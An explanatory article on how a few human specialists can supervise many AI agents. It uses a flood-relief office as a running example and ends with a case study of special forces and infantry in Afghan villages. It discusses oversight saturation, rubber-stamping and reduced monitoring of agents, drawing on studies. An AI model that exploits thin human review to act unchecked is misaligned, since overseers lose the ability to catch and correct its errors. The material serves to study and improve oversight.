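# Human specialists supervising many AI agents in deployed teams

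## What it means for specialists to supervise AI agents

In specialist supervision of AI agents, a few people who know a place, a trade or a set of clients well direct and check a much larger number of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps with tools towards a goal. It might search a register, fill in a form and send a letter without a person's help at each step. Among companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% use agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier, according to figures from the consultancy McKinsey in a 2026 column in The Irish Times.

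An organisation can start a hundred more copies of an agent in minutes, but a specialist needs years to learn which families in a district share a house, or which builder's estimates run high, and the organisation cannot copy her. As it adds agents, its output depends less on how much work they can do and more on the specialist's hours and how much of her knowledge reaches the agents.

Suppose a flood-relief office has four caseworkers, each of whom knows one district. Its agents read incoming claims, compare them with maps, photographs and property records, and prepare 400 claims a day, each with a proposed payment. A caseworker needs 12 minutes to check one claim, so checking them all would take 80 hours a day. Four caseworkers who did nothing else for eight hours could check 160 claims, or two in five. If the office doubled the number of agents, that share would drop to one in five. *Risks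 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails.

### Agents, specialists and local knowledge

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A programmer decides in advance what an ordinary program will do in each situation, whereas an agent works out its course of action while it runs. Nobody can inspect that course beforehand, so some of the checking has to happen during or after the work. Foster also counts human attention among the limited resources an agent uses to pursue its goal, alongside computation, money and risk.

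Agents do not reliably catch their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model did the annotation, the systems are older, and a sample of only failed runs cannot show how often agents fail. The findings still suggest that a supervisor who sees only the finished product finds most errors late.

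A specialist is a person who supervises agents and has scarce skill and knowledge of a particular place, trade or group of people. Much of her value lies in local knowledge, meaning knowledge of particular people, places and current circumstances, a good deal of it unwritten. In the flood-relief office, one caseworker might know that the cellars in a certain street take in water from a bad drain every winter, so a photograph of a damp wall there proves little about the flood. The agents have the photograph and the address but no record of the drain. *RecSys Factory* (2026), an account of agents that help run a commercial recommendation system, similarly describes human operators who based decisions on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that nobody had written into the agents' instructions.

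The largest body of data on how much such knowledge improves results comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users whom a classifier rated as novices at their task reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Whether they were programmers by trade made little difference. These results call for caution because an AI rated both success and expertise from the same transcript, so a user who writes confidently may score well on both. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working grasp of a subject is nearly enough for coding. That may not hold for local knowledge, since someone with a working grasp of claims in general would still not know about the drain.

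### Approving, watching and reviewing

Supervision is everything a specialist does to direct agents and check their work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight somewhat more narrowly, as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour. They add that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, partly because people tire of approving things.

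Writers usually classify supervision by the person's position relative to the "loop", the machine's cycle of acting and observing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the drawbacks of each position.

- **In the loop**, the specialist approves each decision before it takes effect. This is the strongest control and the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. If each flood claim took ten steps and each step needed approval, the four caseworkers would face 4,000 approvals a day and could give each one about 29 seconds.
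- **On the loop**, the specialist lets the agents run, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. The agents keep their speed, but the specialist has to stay vigilant for long stretches and needs some signal that tells a bad action from a merely unusual one.
- **Over the loop**, the specialist sets the aims and afterwards reviews results across many cases. This works at almost any volume. Its cost falls on individuals, because a family with a wrongly refused claim waits until a review turns the mistake up.

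Specialists can also review individual cases after the agent has done the work but before the result takes effect, a pattern that *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists as common. In the flood-relief office, a caseworker who checks a payment before the bank sends it can still stop it. The same review describes agents that run alone until they meet a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation, and then halt and ask. An agent escalates when it stops to pass a decision to a specialist.

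Most offices will want a mixture of these positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing between them according to the stakes, with individual approval for large sums or vulnerable people. It also holds that approving every action of an agent on a long task is impossible by construction. That is an overstatement, because Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, and many users do. Experienced users do this less often, though. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users switched on blanket approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to watching the agent, rather than as neglect. That is plausible, although a count of interruptions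 cannot show whether they came at the right moments.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from the agent's ability. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how specialists supervise an agent. An office can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a less capable one run alone on a simple, well-bounded job.

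### What supervisors do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers about their work supervising agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Thirteen of the developers had programmed for seven years or more, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of work.

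*Control set in advance* covers what developers do before the agent has a task. Developers wrote files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and chose how much it could do on its own. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent then did.

Once there was a task, the developer and agent moved on to *joint planning*. They drafted a plan and revised it together, and the developer split the work into pieces small enough to test one at a time. It was hard to judge how much to spell out, because the agent often lacks information that seems obvious to a person.

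*Monitoring* during the run was rare. Most developers never deliberately read the agent's running account of its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took too long. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

*Later review* took up most of the conversation. Developers reviewed more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let the agent run freely on a demonstration. Review was slow because the developers had not written the code themselves, and after each correction they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed other parts.

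A good part of supervision happens before there is anything to check. The 12 minutes per claim in the flood-relief office cover only later review. Any time the caseworkers spend writing instructions or planning with the agents is additional and comes out of the same 32 hours.

The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, so they took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd. In subjects they did not know, they tended to trust the agent; one shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They may be right, but interviews cannot show how many errors got through. Some of the shortcuts would also work poorly in other fields.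 A claims office has no test suite to run against a proposed payment, and a caseworker covering a sick colleague's district is dealing with unfamiliar cases, the kind of work the developers checked least.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors state. The participants worked mainly in well-resourced firms and gave their agents small tasks, which made monitoring easy to skip. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the division into four partly reflects their questions. The finding on monitoring will probably hold up least well over time, because agents now take on much longer jobs.

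Supervising several agents at once adds the work of keeping track of them. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers from their own research organisation who regularly do this, mostly with two to four sessions open. The developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which session was doing what. The researchers then built a planning tool and dashboard and tried it with 16 developers. Their rate of completed tasks rose by 63%, but they did not report a significant gain in control or in their success at redirecting an agent. Keeping up with agents is apparently easier to improve than judging or steering their work.

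### How organisations run agents today

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. For evaluating output, 74% rely mainly on people. Builders said they limited their agents to keep them reliable.

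Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation, fewer than the headline number. With 31 answers, sampling error alone makes the 74% uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their professional networks, and they advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

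Newer figures suggest that agents do more between human decisions, at least in programming. Anthropic found that in the Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, one instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Across almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface, 73% appeared to have some form of human involvement. An AI classified these actions, nearly half of which were software work.

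Outside software, companies still seem cautious. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, a 2026 article in the Russian trade press, reports a survey by Tata Consultancy Services of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. Only 10% of their organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without human approval. Forty-four percent of the executives said important information is kept within single departments or scattered through documents, where AI systems have trouble using it.

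One system that Pan and colleagues studied does work similar to the flood-relief office's. Its agents prepare requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians. They look up the coverage, review the medical need, then identify risks, always in that order. A second AI model scores the confidence of each result, and experts receive the low-scoring cases along with a random sample of the rest. The team learns about remaining mistakes slowly, through financial losses or patients' delayed approvals. Similarly, a flood-relief caseworker would hear of a wrong refusal that nobody checked only if the family appealed.

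## Finding out what the specialists know that the agents do not

Before an office decides what agents may do alone, it has to find out what sort of knowledge it relies on from its caseworkers and whether that knowledge improves decisions. "Our caseworkers know their districts" is too vague a basis for that decision. The flood-relief caseworker who knows about the bad drain could explain it in one sentence, and every agent could then use it. She may also have a feeling that a certain claimant is exaggerating, which she can't put into words and which may be wrong.

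### Four kinds of local knowledge

The best-known account of local knowledge is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that a central authority could not run an economy well because it lacks "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the shipper who fills half-empty vessels and the estate agent who makes a living from passing opportunities. Statistics cannot give the central authority this knowledge, he argued, because compiling them means grouping things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that require such knowledge.

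This argument applies only partly to agents, because they can read every claim in full and don't need to work from averages. They still lack anything that was never written down or that has changed since it was recorded. Hayek's phrase covers both gaps, but they need different remedies.

*Facts never recorded* are often easy to state. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. The rule worked, but it hardly belonged in a formal procedure. A stronger model would do little to fill a gap like this, except guess at the drain from a run of similar claims in one street. Better data access helps if the fact is in someone else's files, such as a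 water company's repair log. Otherwise a person has to write it down. Doing so can bring quick gains. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition in which some teams reported beating standard automated methods by adding rules from the trade, such as thresholds for credit risk.

*Facts that change faster than records*, such as a bridge reopening yesterday or a family moving in with relatives, are a matter of data access. A live feed from the roads department would give the agents the bridge's current status. A stronger model with last month's address would still send the family's letter to the wrong house. Writing these facts down helps only briefly because the notes also go out of date, so somebody has to stay in touch with the district.

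*Skill that cannot be fully stated* is tacit knowledge in the strict sense. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell, and gave the example of recognising a face among thousands without being able to say how. Writers on organisations often use "tacit" more loosely. *Hivemind* (2026), for instance, attributes much unshared tacit knowledge to lack of time and to people deliberately hiding what they know. Knowledge that people hide or lack the time to explain is knowledge they could explain, so much of this "tacit" knowledge must be plain facts that nobody has recorded.

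A stronger model can close a gap in skill if it has enough past cases to learn from. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with chest X-ray programs that had learned from 224,316 images. The programs did about as well on average, though nobody had spelled out for them how a radiologist reads an image. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) restates the conditions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set for trusting an expert's intuition: surroundings regular enough to learn from, and long practice with feedback. A model needs much the same, so it could often acquire the intuitions most worth trusting, if the office has kept enough cases and their outcomes. An office that sees a serious flood once in ten years probably has too few for a model to learn from.

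*Trust that makes people disclose or cooperate* comes from a relationship, which neither a stronger model nor better data access supplies. Special forces in Afghan villages depended on it, and so do college advisers. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who held 5,269 meetings with students while an algorithm flagged those at risk. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that students had told them about and that the administrative data lacked. With a student's permission, an adviser can record what the student discloses so that an algorithm can use it, but getting the student to disclose it is the difficult part. The study did not compare advisers with a chatbot, though, and some people may find a machine easier to confide in than an official.

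### Drawing the knowledge out

Specialists who are asked to describe their work leave out much of it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a study of three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck. On average, they left out 71% of the clinical knowledge a learner needs, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They did so unintentionally, because much of the work had become automatic after years of practice.

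When an interviewer prompted three expert surgeons, the share of steps they described rose from 44% to 66%, which still left out about a third. These percentages are rough because they come from only three experts and one operation. The true omissions may be larger, because the full list of steps came from interviews with other surgeons and so lacks anything that no surgeon could put into words.

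The prompting came from cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for identifying the knowledge and reasoning behind skilled work. Hoffman advises interviewers to read the manuals first, because asking an expert on terrain "What is limestone?" wastes her time. A common interview technique is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and two colleagues developed in 1988 in a project with fire commanders, according to Klein's website. The interviewer goes back over one difficult real case several times, rather than asking how the expert usually works. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases* (Islam, Weir and colleagues, 2015) describes four phases, which the flood-relief office could use as follows.

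1. **Choose an incident.** The caseworker picks a recent claim that was hard to judge and tells the story from beginning to end. Suppose it is a claim for a ruined kitchen that she first meant to pay and then refused.
2. **Build a timeline.** She and the interviewer put the events in order, mark each point where she made a decision, and note what she was trying to achieve there. It turns out that she changed her mind before the surveyor's report arrived.
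3. **Deepen.** The interviewer returns to each decision and asks what she noticed, where the information came from and what it reminded her of. She remembers that the photograph showed a tide mark lower than the one next door.
4. **Ask what if.** The interviewer changes the facts. Would she have paid if the house had stood lower than its neighbour? If the claimant had been a tenant? Her answers show how far the rule reaches.

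Islam and colleagues used the method with ten infectious-disease specialists, who averaged 18.5 years of experience. They found that these doctors often chose to watch and wait instead of prescribing an antibiotic. A database of prescriptions would not record that decision. Agents that learn only from an office's completed actions will miss such decisions too.

Hoffman also offers a shorter version of the method, in which the expert walks through her most recent case, and a list of questions for what he calls a knowledge audit. One question is about times when the expert disagreed with what the data or equipment indicated. Another is about times when she noticed something that others missed, and whether she was right. Both questions suit a caseworker who has been correcting agents for a few weeks.

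The number of interviews depends on what the office wants to learn. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response*, a study of ten responders to emergencies such as Cyclone Idai, gives five or six experts as the point at which new interviews stop yielding new themes. That may hold for general skills, but not for facts about places, since only one of the four caseworkers can tell the office about the drain. A two-hour interview would also take up scarce time that the office could use for ten claim checks.

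Evidence suggests the effort is worthwhile when the learners are people. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which training built on these methods improved results by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. Agents learn differently, and writing the knowledge down for them is a separate task.

Specialists may also have reasons not to share what they know. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own line of work and extracted reusable knowledge from what they wrote and said. They then asked some participants for permission to let other professionals use it, and others for permission to let AI systems use it. Participants were less willing to let AI systems use it, and their reasons included loss of control and fear of replacement. Those who did agree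 to AI use released their conversations with colleagues less often than their finished work or written reasoning. They expected to share more if they kept some control and received credit. Nobody's job was at stake in the simulation, so real caseworkers may well be warier. Before asking caseworkers for interviews, an office should settle who may use the interviews and what will happen to the caseworkers' jobs.

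### Testing whether a specialist adds information

Interviews produce a list of what specialists believe matters. Some of those beliefs will be false, and the obvious check, comparing the specialist's accuracy with the agents', can give the wrong answer.

Suppose 100 claims look alike to the agents, and ten of them are invalid. The agents approve all 100 and are right 90% of the time. A caseworker marks 30 as doubtful, including nine of the ten invalid ones. She wrongly doubts 21 valid claims and misses one invalid claim, so she is right only 78% of the time. But 30% of the claims she doubts are invalid, compared with about 1.4% of those she passes, and the agents could not have told the two groups apart. The office should therefore ask for more evidence on the 30 doubtful claims rather than refuse them all or ignore her doubts.

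Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this idea into a statistical test. Call everything the algorithm can see about a case X, the eventual outcome Y, and the expert's judgement Ŷ. If the expert adds nothing to X, then among cases with the same X her judgement is unrelated to the outcome, which statisticians write as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X. The test tries to refute that assumption:

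1. Pair up cases that are identical, or as close as possible, in everything the algorithm sees.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin, and on heads swap the expert's two judgements. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000. The share of these shuffled versions with as few errors as the real one, or fewer, is the probability that the expert did so well by luck.

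The researchers applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for eight signs, such as blood pressure and pulse, one of which depends on the patient's sex. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return.

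The doctors were right 55% of the time, compared with 79% for the score at its most accurate cut-off. But in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. It would have changed nothing in the other 956, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the score's inputs, the 44 affected pairs should have split about evenly. The probability of such an uneven split by chance is below 0.1%. The doctors could ask, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

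Much of the doctors' poor accuracy came from caution. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and so sent home just 1% of the patients at risk. The score's more accurate cut-off would have sent home 27% of those at-risk patients. With a cut-off as cautious as the doctors, the score was right 53% of the time, slightly less often than they were.

#### When no two cases are identical

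Identical pairs quickly become rare as the algorithm uses more inputs. Just nine inputs split 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups, most of them tiny. Alur, Raghavan and Shah therefore replace "identical" with "indistinguishable". They choose a class of models that an organisation could realistically use, and sort cases into groups within which no model f in that class usefully predicts the outcome Y from the inputs X, meaning that the covariance between f(X) and Y is at most some small number α. Then they check whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome within each group.

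If it does, they prove that combining it with the group's average beats every model in the class. The squared error falls by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², give or take 2α. The exact gain is the squared covariance divided by the variance of Ŷ, and the factor of 4 comes from the fact that this variance is at most a quarter when Ŷ lies between 0 and 1. In the example of the 100 claims, the covariance is 0.09 − 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.06, so the guaranteed gain is 0.0144 and the exact gain is about 0.017. Using the judgments of the caseworker with the lower accuracy therefore reduces the error from 0.090 to 0.073, or by almost a fifth.

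Eight programs and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and overall neither side did clearly better. All eight programs reported a collapse in 148 patients (29.6%). The published rates suggest that 42 of these patients did not have one, and that the three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of them. The radiologists also missed between 7% and 27% of the real cases in this group. They saw only the X-ray, so where they corrected the programs, they did it by reading the same image better, not by knowing outside facts. A newer program could remove that kind of advantage. The test by itself cannot show whether a specialist has extra facts or a better rule.

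*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the broader method to the bleeding patients again, which reduced the 669 groups to seven. The doctors' decisions still carried information that simple models could not extract, but adding them did not significantly reduce the average error (0.136 against 0.144). Most of their value lay in one group. A rule that consulted the doctor only for that group would have automated 86% of decisions and cut needless admissions from 77% to 54% of the patients who could safely have gone home. But it would have caught only 97.4% of patients at risk, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect. A specialist can therefore add information and still be worth consulting on only a minority of cases.

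#### A version for the flood-relief office

An office without a statistician can run a simpler test. The office picks 20 pairs of old claims that look alike to the agents, where one claim in each pair later proved invalid. A caseworker who did not handle any of them says which claim in each pair she thinks was invalid. If she were guessing by coin toss, she would have about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more pairs right (21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of right and wrong answers). So if she gets 15 right, the office can be fairly confident that she knows something the agents don't.

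How much she knows is much less certain. A score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from 51% to 91%. A poor score also proves little, because a caseworker who is right three times in four would score 15 or more only about 62% of the time. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 26, the same caseworker would pass about 95% of the time.

Claims with photographs and letters never match exactly, so the office will have to pair claims for which the agents proposed the same payment and estimated the same risk. A pass then means that the specialist adds something to these agents' judgments. A better model might catch up with her, so the office should repeat the test when it changes models. It should also ask her for a reason after each choice. If she says "the drain", the office can give that fact to the agents and run the pairs again. If her advantage disappears, it came from an unrecorded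 fact, but if it remains, it probably comes from skill or from something she has not yet managed to say.

### Habit and prejudice

A sceptic will object that much apparent expertise is habit and some of it is prejudice, and there is good evidence that habit plays a part. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on 15 experts who predicted the winners of A/B tests, experiments that show different versions of a web page to different visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and were no more accurate when they felt sure. Yet they agreed with one another so strongly that their 15 opinions were worth fewer than two independent ones. An office therefore cannot rely on its caseworkers' confidence or agreement as evidence that they are right.

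*Man and machine* (2026), which compares judges with algorithms, distinguishes between relevant information and noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. Both influence the judge, and the algorithm sees neither. The pair test is good at screening out noise. If a caseworker doubts people who avoid her eye, but honest claimants avoid it as often as dishonest ones, her doubts will not help her choose, and she will score around ten out of 20. The 15 web experts would have failed this kind of test.

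It deals less well with prejudice, because the people who decided the recorded outcomes may have shared the prejudice. If officials have long been quicker to reject claims from one housing estate, a caseworker who distrusts the estate will appear accurate at picking out rejected claims. The X-ray study is open to a milder form of this doubt, because its right answers were majority votes of five other radiologists. And if a family doesn't appeal a refusal, the claim stays in the files as invalid, which makes the refusal look correct.

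The outcome should come from someone who did not know what the caseworker thought, such as a surveyor who visits both houses. Both claimants in a pair should also share the characteristic under suspicion. If both live on the estate, the caseworker cannot use distrust of the estate to identify the invalid claim, so any success must come from something else. Addresses should stay visible, because hiding them would also hide the drain.

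Even then, passing the test doesn't make her judgement fair. Invalid claims may be more common among people with poor paperwork, but using that against an individual can be unjust or illegal, even if it predicts invalid claims well. Alur and his co-authors also caution that their test covers one notion of expertise, and that an expert's failure is not a recommendation to automate.

Specialists' knowledge is harder to test when their actions change the outcome. A college adviser who sends a struggling student to a tutor may save the student, which makes the adviser's worry look mistaken. Schechtman and colleagues adapted the test to this situation. For five of the 20 types of intervention that advisers could log, they found that the choice of students was related to later results in ways the administrative data did not explain. These five types made up about two-thirds of all interventions.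 The researchers say only that advisers "plausibly" used what they knew to choose the students. They also prove that past records alone cannot establish this, because the records never show what would have happened to the same student without the help. To test the knowledge of a caseworker whose advice changes what a family does next, the office would need an experiment that randomly chose which of two similar families got her attention first.

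## How special forces were combined with infantry in Afghan villages

From 2010, the United States military wanted small teams of special forces to live in more Afghan villages than it had teams for, so it split the teams in half and filled out each half with ordinary infantry. The infantry were a general force, meaning workers who lack the specialists' knowledge but whom an organisation can add in large numbers. They did better than many special forces officers expected, but the programme grew too fast for anyone to supervise properly.

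### Living in the village

Special forces are small, highly trained military units. The US Army's Green Berets, who operate in twelve-person teams and have trained foreign fighters since the Vietnam War, were the best suited to village work. By 2009 special forces in Afghanistan had spent years on raids to kill or capture insurgents, but the insurgency had kept growing. Several commanders concluded that they could not hold the countryside without help from its residents.

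Special forces ran a programme called Village Stability Operations from 2010 to 2014. SIGAR's *Stabilization* (2018), a review by the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, describes its four phases. A team first studied an area, got to know the inhabitants and set up a small base in or near a village. Once the community accepted the team, and only then, it moved to the second phase and recruited villagers into an armed guard, the Afghan Local Police. Next it tried to connect the village council to the district government, which was supposed to supply resources in return for security. Finally it repeated the process in neighbouring villages and handed over to Afghan forces.

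The local police had no power of arrest and were meant to defend their own villages. In *Village Stability Operations and the Evolution of SOF Command and Control*, Knarr and Nutsch explain that a member of the shura, the council of elders, had to nominate each recruit, and the district police chief had to approve him. President Hamid Karzai and the American ambassador had feared that the local police would become predatory militias. The nomination rule was a sensible protection because elders might know that a recruit worked for a local strongman, while a foreign soldier checking his papers would not.

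The early teams had a lot to learn. Captain Mike Penn led one into Khakrez, a district of Kandahar province, in January 2010 and found that nobody wanted to join. A villager eventually told him that they did not want to be fooled again. They had once protected the area themselves, then handed in their weapons under a national disarmament programme, which Penn had never heard of. The foreign troops left, and the villagers suffered badly for a couple of years.

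His team went door to door and, by his estimate, walked 200 miles in its first 45 days. It still could not tell whether the hostility between the villages and the district government came from the Taliban or from tribal rivalry, since most of the villagers belonged to a different tribe from the police. Other teams spent months talking to the wrong people, sometimes to supposed village leaders who were really messengers for the insurgents.

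The United States had tried something similar in Vietnam, where squads of Marines lived alongside village militias in Combined Action Platoons. Bing West's book *The Village* follows one squad. According to Small Wars Journal's review, many of the Marines died in the effort, but the village mostly stayed under government control until South Vietnam fell in 1975. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one village that became the subject of a book, but it suggests that fighters from outside the special forces can learn a place if they live there long enough.

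### Splitting the teams

Green Berets ran the first Afghan sites alone. As the programme grew, General David Petraeus, who commanded the international forces, brought in Navy SEALs and Marine special operations teams, but there were still too few teams. In the autumn of 2010 two special forces commanders, Donald Bolduc and Scott Miller, talked with him about using conventional infantry. Bolduc wanted the infantry to take part in the village work under special forces supervision, as well as guard the bases.

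Petraeus told SIGAR that he added two infantry battalions of several hundred soldiers each and split all the Green Beret teams in half. Each half received at least one infantry squad, which has about nine soldiers, and the number of sites doubled. A village that would once have had twelve specialists now had six, plus the infantry. Petraeus called the expansion "a big-time race against the clock". International troops were due to hand over security to the Afghans by the end of 2014.

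The leaders of the Army's special operations command objected. According to Bolduc's account in Knarr and Nutsch, they asked why anyone but special forces should do special forces work, and they thought splitting the teams put them at unacceptable risk. Bolduc disagreed with them, so he may not have presented their case at its strongest.

The first battalion sent was the 1st Battalion of the 16th Infantry, which took the name Task Force Iron Ranger. It left 46 days after receiving its orders, 20 of which it spent training in the field, and reached Afghanistan at the end of January 2011. Knarr and Nutsch count five village sites in April 2010, 46 in March 2011 and 103 by the end of 2011. SIGAR gives 41 village teams for June 2011, so the two sources evidently count somewhat different things, but both describe very fast growth.

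### What the infantry added

The fullest account of the battalion's work is Craig Whiteside's *Innovation in Integration* (Small Wars Journal, 2013). Whiteside, a retired infantry officer, argues for making such combinations permanent. He relies partly on an interview with the battalion's commander and on the unit's own assessment of its deployment, so his account is closer to advocacy than to an independent evaluation.

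The combined teams soon worked in 58 locations. Infantry made up about three-quarters of each patrol, so a patrol of eight would typically have included two special forces soldiers. The infantry also met local officials and maintained relationships with them, which soldiers sent only to guard a base would not be expected to do.

Some of the gains were mundane. One special forces unit had been getting its supplies by air although an allied unit was stationed within sight of it. The battalion brought mechanics, medics and cooks, found containers of spare parts that other sites could use, and ran a regular 14-day supply convoy in western Afghanistan. Its officers handled promotions, discipline and leave for their scattered soldiers, often over Skype. This left the special forces with more time for the villages.

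The infantry also stayed longer, serving for twelve months while special forces teams rotated after seven. Four months into Iron Ranger's tour, new teams replaced most of the special forces. The infantry then knew the local politics and routines better than the specialists they were supposed to assist. Whiteside reports that this gave them credibility with the newcomers, though he doesn't show how much of their knowledge the new teams used.

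The gap between the special forces and the infantry had been smaller than expected from the start. Most special forces teams were not specialists in the area. They had learned languages other than Pashto and depended on interpreters as much as the infantry did. Years of raiding had also left them out of practice at training local forces. Their main advantage was a method for raising a village guard, though they also had better military skills and, often, more aptitude for dealing with strangers. They had to gain much of their local knowledge by living in the village, and the infantry could do the same.

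Whiteside admits that the arrangement was risky and owed a lot to unusually good leaders. A cap on numbers had also allowed the battalion's commanders to leave behind soldiers who seemed unsuited to the work. In March 2012, a squad leader from a later battalion, assigned to a village team in Kandahar, murdered more than a dozen Afghan civilians. His battalion commander rated the unit's experience as 80% positive, 10% middling and 10% terrible, and counted the murders in the terrible 10%. Knarr and Nutsch say that if people had followed the programme's rules on vetting, mentoring and accountability, the leadership might have noticed the warning signs.

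### What fast growth did to the programme

In June 2011 American and Afghan officials agreed to triple the target for the local police, from 10,000 to 30,000. According to SIGAR, there were 6,500 local police then, more than 16,000 in the summer of 2012 and about 22,000 in the spring of 2013. The special forces peaked at 80 teams in mid-2012, or about one team for every 200 police, and then began to withdraw. The number of police per team probably rose after that, although some districts had by then passed to Afghan control and no longer had a team.

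The vetting of recruits suffered early. In Wardak province, the governor turned a militia into local police without the approval of the communities it was supposed to protect. The militia remained predatory, and the international command eventually disbanded 260 of its members. In parts of the north, powerful men pushed the elders aside and picked the recruits themselves. But absorbing a militia did not always make things worse. A 2013 American embassy cable suggested that one militia in Kunduz may have become more disciplined as part of the police than a neighbouring militia that the authorities disbanded.

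Mentoring also got shorter. The programme's guidance recommended two years with special forces, but some police units had less than one. Teams that had to leave on schedule handed over units that did not meet the programme's standards, and insurgents overran some of the checkpoints.

The military also changed how it chose villages. The pilot sites were in communities that welcomed the teams and that Taliban from elsewhere were trying to control. Later planners often gave priority to valuable terrain, such as districts near the ring road that links Afghanistan's main cities, but this was a poor substitute for local willingness. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Afghanistan's Local Defense Forces* (2025) argues that a campaign against insurgents is more likely to succeed when local people are prepared to confront them and have the means to do so. Willingness had been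 scarce from the beginning, and more soldiers could not create it. Even among the early sites, which planners chose because they looked favourable, 60% had serious difficulty recruiting.

Not all the special forces had the community ties that justified putting them in charge. A person who worked with a team of SEALs in eastern Afghanistan told SIGAR that the team had no point of contact in the community and no information about its social structure. A Green Beret team in Kandahar in 2013 left community relations to its support staff and concentrated on security. SIGAR did hear of many special forces soldiers who made a real effort to know the villagers.

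Part of the trouble was that officials could easily count police. Knarr and Nutsch describe recruitment figures as a "ready-made metric" that drew attention away from the slower work of connecting villages to their government. Adding infantry had relieved one shortage, but Petraeus then ran out of civilian development staff from the embassy, and the soldiers who replaced them were not trained for the job.

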